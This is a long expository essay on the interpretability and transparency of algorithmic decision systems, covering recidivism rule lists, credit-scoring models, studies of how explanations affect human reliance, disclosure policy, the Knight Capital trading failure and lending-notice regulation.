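Rudin uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that owners should not use a black box for a high-stakes decision and explain it afterwards, because the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, the owner could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and none of the ten can tell whose explanation is wrong.

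This argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations, because each makes a single claim that is easy to check. Rudin instead objects that a lender cannot know which change would be easiest for the applicant to make.

Rudin also has practical reasons for preferring simple models. COMPAS, the program whose secrecy Eric Loomis challenged in Wisconsin, needs more than 130 inputs. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake on their forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, the figure is 3%. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, according to Rudin, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it.

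Rudin argues that the usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate, is a myth, at least for data in tables whose columns have plain meanings. DARPA, the US military's research agency, once illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart that had no numbers on its axes and no data behind it. In Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped much more, because her team could then find and correct errors in the records.

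Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would only require a black box's owner to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. Starting with the milder rule seems better, because it would produce the evidence that the stricter one needs. Companies have little reason to follow either rule voluntarily, because a model that fits on an index card is hard to charge customers for each time they use it, and outsiders could easily work it out if it were kept secret.

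### Three rules for predicting reoffending

The best-known example of an interpretable model comes from CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, applied it to the Florida records that ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS. It produced this list for predicting whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

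1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the prediction is yes. If one of those offences was committed by someone else with the same name, correcting the record changes the prediction to no. He can work this out in a few seconds, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS form.

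CORELS chooses the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

Angelino and colleagues set λ, the penalty per rule, at 0.005, so each added rule had to cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the roughly 6,200 people in each training set. CORELS rules out large groups of rule lists at once and can prove in about a minute that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data, which gives it an unusually strong claim to transparency.

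On people outside the training data, lists almost identical to this one were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Dartmouth researchers Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly reported in 2018 that COMPAS was no more accurate than a formula using only age and number of prior convictions (Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018)). The formula's bias was also almost identical to that of COMPAS (Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*).

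These results reflect badly on COMPAS, but they are weaker evidence about complicated learned models, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Comparing CORELS with methods such as random forests is a better test, and Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on these records. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, likewise found that logistic regression, a standard linear method, predicts reoffending about as well as random forests do.

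All of these models are also rather inaccurate. Just under half of the defendants in the Florida data reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 52% of the time. The best models are right about two-thirds of the time.

The share of correct predictions can also hide real differences between models. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's study and added datasets with ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The extra facts barely changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, because so few people had a risk above 50% that "no" was nearly always the best guess. But they made the model better at ranking people by risk, which matters if a court has places for only some of them on a supervision programme. Two features may therefore be too few. The improved model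 was still a logistic regression, however, so the result supports using more information but not using a black box.

### The FICO challenge

A second test came from lending in 2018, when FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, gave researchers real applications for home equity loans and asked for models that were accurate and explainable. Rudin says the organisers expected entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

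IBM's winning entry was two rules with three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, a difference of about 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. FICO's judges gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions, asked them to work out what the model would predict, and scored each entry on how accurately and quickly they did so. This comes close to a test of simulatability, so it favoured a model with six conditions.

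Rudin's team at Duke University avoided that loss with a longer model. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) groups FICO's 23 features into ten small scorecards, each of which estimates the risk of default. On one scorecard, for example, an outside risk rating of 63 or less adds 1.799 points and a rating above 80 subtracts 1.094. The model combines the ten estimates. It was about as accurate as the other methods the team tried, including neural networks.

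Judging by the two entries, the trade-off seems to depend on how simple a model has to be. A refused applicant could check IBM's rules in her head. Checking the Duke model would take patience or the team's interactive display, even though every part of it has a meaning. Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to release such a model, and said they had perhaps served its customers' needs more than the company's.

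### Why a simple model can match a complicated one

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 60 of them reoffend. Any model that uses only those records must make the same prediction for all 100, so it can be correct for at most 60. A one-line rule predicting that they will all reoffend reaches that limit, and a random forest of 500 trees cannot exceed it. Statisticians use the term "noise" for differences in outcome that the available data cannot predict.

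Noise also allows many different models to be almost equally good. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. On the Florida records, *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* generated 350 nearly optimal models from six yes-or-no features. If a Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

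Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why many models often predict almost equally well in lending, healthcare and criminal justice. When data are noisy, a very flexible model partly learns chance patterns in its training examples and does worse on new cases. Analysts notice this and switch to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these perform nearly as well as the best among them.

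Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman judged simple models by linear formulas and by trees from a 1984 method, which does not look for the best tree overall. Computers can now find an accurate small tree within minutes, even for large datasets.

Her argument holds only if the outcomes are noisy and simple models can approximate the complicated ones reasonably well. It also helps if the features already mean something, as FICO's did. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that it is easy to construct data with an extremely small Rashomon set. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take expertise and computing time that many organisations lack.

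### Equally accurate models can disagree about a person

When Angelino and colleagues limited CORELS to age and prior offences, it produced an even shorter list. The list predicts "yes" for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three, and "no" for everyone else. It is also about as accurate as COMPAS.

A man of 19 with no prior offences gets a "yes" from the first list and a "no" from this one. Overall accuracy gives a court little reason to prefer either list, so his prediction depends on which one somebody chose. Semenova and colleagues argue that disagreement among good models tends to increase with noise. So the conditions that make simple models competitive also make the choice between them more arbitrary for the people affected.

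Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can pick whichever accurate model makes most sense to them. But they then need a reason other than accuracy for their choice. Complicated models have the same problem. Another forest trained on the same borrowers might have approved the applicant whom Lender B refused, but she would have no way of knowing. If the models are two short lists, the man's lawyer can compare them and ask the court why it uses the harsher one.

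### Where the accuracy gap is real

Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate language and image recognition. Outcomes in these fields have little noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. A single pixel or letter also means little by itself. Nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a contract or recognise a face nearly as well as a neural network. The same is true of ranking billions of posts, which depends partly on the content of their text, pictures and video.

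Simple models sometimes also do worse on data in ordinary tables. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On five datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. On the other two it fell further behind, scoring 0.844 against 0.942 and 0.448 against 0.638.

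The second of those gaps suggests that a hard prediction problem isn't necessarily a noisy one. XGBoost scored 0.638 on that dataset, its lowest score on any of the seven, yet the simple models were furthest behind it there. Rudin could object that logistic regression and ordinary trees are not the best simple models available. Still, an owner has to run the comparison on its own data.

Some newer models close most of the gap, but people can read only part of them. XNNTab is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to split its activity into components that people can describe. It scored 0.634 on the dataset where the tree scored 0.448. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts a large network trained in advance to make predictions about new tables. The adapted version predicts by averaging the outcomes of known cases, using weights that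 anyone can inspect. Its accuracy across 55 datasets was about 82.8%, compared with 83.3% for the strongest version of the original.

A lender using that system could show an applicant which past borrowers counted most against her, but not why the system treated them as similar to her, because it measures similarity using 512 learned numbers per person. Rudin's colleagues built an image-recognition network with the same strength and weakness. It identifies a sparrow by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head and throat, with parts of earlier photographs, but a neural network still computes how similar they are. Both systems fail the test of simulatability, though they reveal more than a list of reasons that a separate method produces afterwards.

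### Bad data and unjust rules

A model can be readable and still rest on data that nobody has checked. Lipton cites a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive. A doctor who read the rule would probably object, but experiments have found that people who read simple models do not always catch the models' mistakes.

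Other faults are invisible even to a careful reader. The CORELS list predicts new charges rather than new crimes, and its rules don't show whether police in Broward County charged some people more readily than others for the same conduct. Rudin names trust in the dataset as one of the false assumptions people make when they use a black box, but people who use a three-rule list also make it.

The CORELS lists also produce a racial gap in errors similar to the one ProPublica found in COMPAS, although they do not use race. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants and had more past crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6), which Angelino and colleagues suggest as an explanation for the gap.

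A court that reads the list can therefore see how the gap probably arises, which it could not do with COMPAS. It can also see that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a "yes", while a woman of the same age with no record gets a "no". The court needs a separate standard to decide whether either of these is acceptable. A simple rule can also be unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme did enormous harm by calculating welfare debts from a simple average of people's income.

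## What people do with the information they are given

The three rules that CORELS produced are about as easy to read as a model can be, but publishing them changes nothing until somebody reads them, notices a fault and objects. Whether an owner publishes a simple model or explains a complicated one, the consequences depend on what people do with the information they receive.

### Ten limits of transparency

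*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) sets out ten limits of the transparency ideal. Most of them block a particular step between disclosure and accountability.

Four of the limits of transparency concern the release of information. Disclosure can expose vulnerable groups to hostile authorities. Professionals often protect their expertise by showing only part of their work. Openness does not reliably create trust, so owners have one less reason to be open. And people often argue as if the only choice were between total secrecy and total openness. Edward Snowden avoided that choice when he gave his files on government surveillance to journalists and let them decide what to publish. The protective orders that Wexler recommends for criminal trials are a similar compromise.

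Two problems keep information from reaching a forum. An owner can hide a damaging record among many others, a tactic Pasquale calls obfuscation. Transparency also tends to leave individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, and few have the time.

A person can see a system without understanding it, and even the people who build a system sometimes cannot understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, its engineers could not pinpoint the fault, although they had complete access to the system.

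Algorithmic systems are harder to judge because they change over time. Published code and data describe a system at one moment, so a claimant challenging a decision made in March may learn little from the version running in June.

The last limit is power, which affects whether exposure has consequences. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have stayed in business despite repeated exposure, partly because it is often impossible to trace a piece of data back to its source. When exposure has no effect, the public may become more cynical.

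Ananny and Crawford argue from examples, so they show that each failure can happen but not how often it does. They propose looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the software, instead of only inside it.

### A critical audience

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people with the ability and interest to question it. One of their examples is a British rail franchise that the government had to cancel in 2012 because of modelling mistakes. Officials found the mistakes while preparing to defend the award in court against Virgin Trains, which had lost the bidding. Virgin had expert staff, money for lawyers and a valuable contract to win back. Few people affected by a public algorithm have any of these, and a government register of algorithms does not provide them.

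People with little individual power can sometimes make use of information together. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, gave workers no way to share information about the clients who set the tasks. A separate tool called Turkopticon let them see which clients behaved badly. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, use this example and argue that transparency is meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and gives them some way to act.

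### A visible model can hide its own mistakes

Even people who pay attention to a disclosed model may not catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some, the model used all eight, and for others only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave almost identical predictions, so only the presentation differed.

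As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model's good predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The more important test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices cut to a tenth.

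In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the visible formula did no harm. In the fourth, the harm returned, but it essentially disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula probably did harm because people who were busy with it paid less attention to the apartment. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a similar shift in attention in an eye-tracking experiment on nurses' schedules. Participants who received explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan, and accepted the AI's advice about as often as before.

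The apartment experiments show that a person who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when that output is wrong. A model can therefore pass Lipton's test of simulatability without its users being good at checking it. The experiments used one kind of model and amateurs who earned a flat fee however well they guessed, so they do not show that experts with more at stake would make the same mistake.

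### Explanations that persuade

After-the-fact explanations have a similar problem. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews or book reviews, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test, and paid them more for correct answers. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, while others also saw explanations, such as the words that LIME identified as most important.

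On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The explanation improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The same pattern appeared on the law school questions. On the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes themselves, explaining the AI's choice did not reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong.

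Many earlier studies had reported that explanations make people more accurate, but their AI systems were much more accurate than the participants. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together about 75%. If an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept advice of that quality, whether it is right or wrong, they gain 8.7 points of accuracy from the good advice and lose 1.3 points from the bad, for a net gain of 7.4 points. The system's owner could then truthfully report that explanations had improved its staff's decisions, even though the staff were catching fewer of the system's mistakes.

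Fluent explanations from language models have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
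| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links to sources were the only addition that clearly helped with both right and wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it did not. In one such explanation, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half.

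When an explanation leaves something out, readers have no contradiction to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect in a model's written reasoning. A bank would benefit from this if its model used postcodes and its explanations left them out.

Disclosing more of how the AI reached its advice doesn't necessarily help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

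A more promising approach is to give people the case against the AI's answer as well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with science and mathematics exam questions that were too hard for most participants to check. People accepted 54% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an argument for the answer, and 47% with arguments for and against it. Those who saw both arguments also accepted more of the right answers than those who had no explanation. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences are uncertain. Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

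### Do professionals do better?

Professionals can check an explanation against what they already know, and some trials with doctors have had more encouraging results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four of them improved, but 20 got worse.

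Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to 101 radiologists. Those who received a step-by-step explanation from a language model were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who received little more than a diagnosis. But the model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it did not, so better advice may account for part of the gain. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model did equally well in every format, they found no significant benefit from the steps, though this left fewer cases to compare.

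A third group of doctors received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the top one was wrong, they still chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, even though the list gave them four alternatives. Doctors who received a single wrong diagnosis accepted it far less often, in 25% to 31% of cases.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, an AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Explanations may therefore help experts a little, but they are not enough for an owner to assume that its staff will catch a model's mistakes.

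### Why most mandated disclosure fails

Governments required companies to disclose information long before they worried about algorithms, and the results have often been poor. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) blame lawmakers, companies and the people who receive the information. Lawmakers like disclosure rules because they seem to solve a problem at little public expense. Companies have little reason to write clearly. Most importantly, people often cannot use what they receive, and each new notice competes for their attention with the many they already ignore. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can harm the people it is supposed to protect, for example by letting lawmakers avoid passing a stronger rule.

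Ben-Shahar (2014), in a summary of their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". *Defending Disclosure*, a review of the book in The Regulatory Review, objects that this goes too far and ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies and found that many were ineffective because the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who received it. They found that some did work, and they argue that a policy works only if people use the information in their own decisions and the disclosing organisation then changes its behaviour in response.

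Their leading example of success is restaurant hygiene grades. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to post an A, B or C in 1998. The letter reduces a long inspection report to something anyone can understand, and customers can compare restaurants because they all use the same scale. Customers see the grade at the door, when they are deciding where to eat, and they can respond to a bad one by eating elsewhere, which costs the owner money.

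The experiments on AI advice suggest these conditions matter for algorithms too. People did worst with the most complicated visible formula, and a short warning beside the unusual apartment worked better than the formula. Most people ignored sources they could have opened with one click.

The evidence for hygiene grades has weakened, however. An influential study credited them with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. Ho et al. later re-examined this result with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure* and found that it did not hold up, partly because a large salmonella outbreak in southern California had distorted the comparison. The original study also found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that an A grade increased a restaurant's revenue. The grades may therefore have rewarded restaurants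 for better scores without making customers healthier.

A lender could similarly be required to tell people, before they apply, that it wrongly refuses an estimated 20 in 100 creditworthy applicants, compared with an industry average of 9. An applicant could then try another lender first. Someone who depends on a benefits office can't choose a different one, so even a clear disclosure of its error rate would be of little use to her without a right to appeal.

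### Readers with more time and expertise

Most of this research concerns individuals who spend a few minutes on each decision. But journalists, regulators and litigants can spend months on a disclosure that the public never reads, and they may need to find only one serious fault. ProPublica measured COMPAS's errors without needing defendants to understand the system, and expert witnesses found the undisclosed function in New York's DNA program without needing the public to read its code.

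The apartment experiments also support this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's formula, noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment to trigger that mistake. They write that such a weakness would have been harder to find if the model had been hidden. Seeing the formula helped the researchers predict the mistake, although it distracted participants from it.

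Experts and the public need different information. The researchers could not have used a single letter grade, and a full formula is worse than useless to many applicants, so an owner may have to provide both. AI can now summarise a long technical disclosure for anyone who asks, which reduces the work of expert reading. But the summary is itself an explanation, and people may accept it too readily.

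Someone also has to pay for expert analysis. Suppose a faulty model costs each of 10,000 applicants £300, and an analysis would cost £100,000. The group has lost £3 million, so the analysis is worthwhile for them collectively, but no single applicant would pay for it. Unless a regulator or newspaper takes up the case, or the applicants sue as a group, the disclosure may have no critical audience.

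Experts also cannot replace the people affected. They can discover that Lender B refuses too many young applicants, but they may be unable to tell that one of those applicants was wrongly recorded as missing a payment.

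## How opacity weakens the accountability of banks

Investors and bank supervisors cannot always check what a bank is selling, even though the investors employ mathematicians and the supervisors can demand records that the public never sees. These advantages should make banks easier to hold to account than most owners of opaque systems, but banks do not always understand their own systems or why their models refuse a loan.

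### Products that buyers cannot check

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a financial product built from a pool of loans. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1 million. The bank sells investors the right to the first $80 million that the pool pays and keeps the rest. If the defaults are independent of each other, the chance that more than 20 borrowers default is less than 1 in 1,000, so the investors will almost always receive their full $80 million.

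A bank that sells a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) knows more than investors about which of the loans in it are bad, but the CDO is supposed to protect investors by making the bank bear the first losses. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed that this works in theory when a bank sells a single CDO. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens when the bank sells thousands of CDOs and chooses which loans go into each.

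In a simplified model, good mortgages default half the time and bad ones always do. The mortgages come in classes, such as loans to people in one state with similar credit scores, and every mortgage in a bad class is bad. Each product contains 100 mortgages from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 default. The product fails to pay about 0.1% of the time if all 100 mortgages are good, but about 45% of the time if 30 are bad.

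Suppose the bank sells 1,000 of these products, built from 1,000 classes of 100 mortgages, and knows that 50 of the classes are bad. If it spreads the 5,000 bad mortgages evenly, about four products will fail. If it puts 30 of them into each of 100 products and scatters the rest, about 47 products will fail, and the bank will keep the money it would have paid on them.

Investors can see which classes each product draws on, but not which classes are bad. They can still look for a group of classes that appear together suspiciously often. There are about 10⁸⁵ possible groups of 50 classes, far too many to check, but in this example investors can compare pairs of classes instead. Two ordinary classes have about 10 products in common, while two bad ones have nearly 40, and a computer can quickly check all 499,500 pairs.

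Arora and colleagues argue that no such shortcut works against a subtler trap. Their argument rests on an unproved assumption about graphs. Draw a dot for every class and every product, and a line wherever a product contains a mortgage from a class. A trap is then a cluster with more lines than chance would produce. The assumption is that no algorithm can reliably tell a random graph from one with a planted cluster in a feasible time, meaning one that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. It applies under several conditions, of which the most important is

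(md²/n)² ≪ MD²/N

Here N is the number of classes, M is the number of products, and D is the number of mortgages in each product. The bank plants d bad mortgages in each of m products, and n is half the number of bad classes. In the example above, the left side is about 13 million and the right side is 10,000, so the assumption does not cover that trap.

Cryptographers have proposed basing encryption on a similar problem, but nobody has proved that it is hard. Arora and colleagues also assumed the problem was almost as hard as known algorithms allowed, so a better algorithm would reduce what a seller could hide.

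If the assumption holds, more disclosure would not help, because every transaction in the model is already public. In some versions of the model, investors cannot prove tampering even after they have lost money. An honest bank has no simple way to prove that it did not tamper with its products, so investors have to assume the worst. In one numerical example, a bank with an average number of bad loans loses about 8.5% of the portfolio's maximum value because buyers cannot check its products. It would lose 2.3% if buyers could check them, and 6.2% if it did not use derivatives.

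A product's design also affects how vulnerable it is to planted loans. An ordinary CDO, like the one in the first example, is less vulnerable than an all-or-nothing product, while a CDO built from other CDOs can be much more vulnerable. Arora and colleagues suggest that sellers could use payout formulas that a few planted loans cannot shift. That would help investors more than publishing the contents of a badly designed product.

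None of this shows that banks planted such traps before the 2008 financial crisis. Arora and colleagues think the usual explanation, faulty pricing models, is probably correct. They warn that their theory would be hard to test on historical data, partly because there is no public record of the trades.

Sellers had simpler ways to exploit what they knew. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, accused Goldman Sachs of letting an investor who was betting against a product called Abacus help choose its mortgages. According to a shorter 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the buyers did not know this and lost almost $1 billion within months. Disclosure would have helped them, but not buyers facing a well-hidden trap, even if those buyers' pricing models had been correct.

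### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A financial firm can also lose track of its own software. Knight Capital was a broker, not a bank, and accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It had an old function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

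In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme on its router's eight servers. The new code was supposed to replace the old Power Peg code, and it reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to install the new code on one server, and nobody noticed because Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error called "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting activated Power Peg, which began sending orders continuously.

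Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the router. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

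SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. It lost roughly $10 million a minute, which took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

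Knight's staff had all the code and 97 messages about the fault, but they could not understand the problem in the time available. An automatic limit would have helped them where publishing the code would not, because it could have stopped the orders before anyone knew the cause. Perrow recommends this kind of loose coupling in his theory of accidents.

The SEC adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers to keep controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders. It therefore did not need to prove that anyone at Knight should have foreseen how the old code, the missing counter and the reused setting would interact. Knight lacked adequate controls to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, or to halt trading when the whole firm exceeded a limit. It agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying most of the findings. According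 to the SEC (2013), this was the first case under the rule.

Knight had plenty of paperwork about its controls. The rule also required its chief executive to certify each year that the controls complied. In March 2012 he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing the difference. Knight's written description of its controls still omitted important trading systems. Reviewers spent much of their time correcting it before they could evaluate anything, and they never considered whether SMARS itself might malfunction.

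### Banks that cannot add up their own risks

Large banks had a slower version of Knight's problem in 2008, when many could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if another institution failed. A bank records every loan and trade, but the records may be in separate systems that identify the same customer differently. Suppose a bank wants to risk no more than $100 million on any one company. If its lending, bond and derivatives desks have exposures of $50 million, $40 million and $30 million to the same company, each exposure is below the limit, and only someone who can add them up will see that the total is above it.

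The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles on combining risk data in January 2013. Under these principles, usually called BCBS 239 after their document number, a bank should be able to combine its risk data accurately, completely and quickly, including during a crisis. The committee expected the largest global banks to comply by January 2016.

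In November 2023 the committee reported that only two of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied with all the principles, and that there was no principle all 31 had fully implemented. A bank that falls short of full compliance may still have most of its data in order. But these banks had been given ten years, and the information would have helped their own managers as well as supervisors. As with Facebook's records of personal data, a regulator cannot get a reliable total from a bank that is unable to calculate it.

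Supervisors can penalize a bank for poor risk management and data governance without understanding every system it uses. American regulators fined Citigroup $400 million in 2020 over weaknesses including these, and about $136 million more in 2024 because it had made too little progress in fixing them. They could judge Citigroup's conduct by whether it had met its commitments to fix its data.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

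American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used complicated machine-learning models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low.

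The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons in these notices is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. Lender A could therefore write "length of employment" without revealing that it wants three years in the same job. The applicant would learn what to check, but not how far she was from approval.

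The commentary also suggests ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of other applicants, and report the factors on which she falls furthest short. This method suits a scorecard, such as those in the Duke team's entry to the FICO challenge. Lender B's forest does not award points for each factor, so the lender's staff would have to estimate them with a method such as SHAP. SHAP can assign a value of zero to a feature that affected the decision, and the lender might then leave a true reason off the notice.

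The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote in a May 2022 circular that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to verify them, which may be impossible for some models. This comes close to Rudin's position, although the CFPB did not require lenders to use interpretable models.

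A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form in Regulation B, which lists common reasons for refusing credit. Lenders must not tick the closest reason if it is not the real one. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to identify the kind of business or purchase that counted against her.

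Both circulars set out the CFPB's interpretation of existing law and were never binding. Under new leadership, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and cut back its enforcement, so lenders in 2026 have less reason to expect it to enforce this interpretation. But the duty to give reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, not from the circulars, and applicants can sue under the act themselves.

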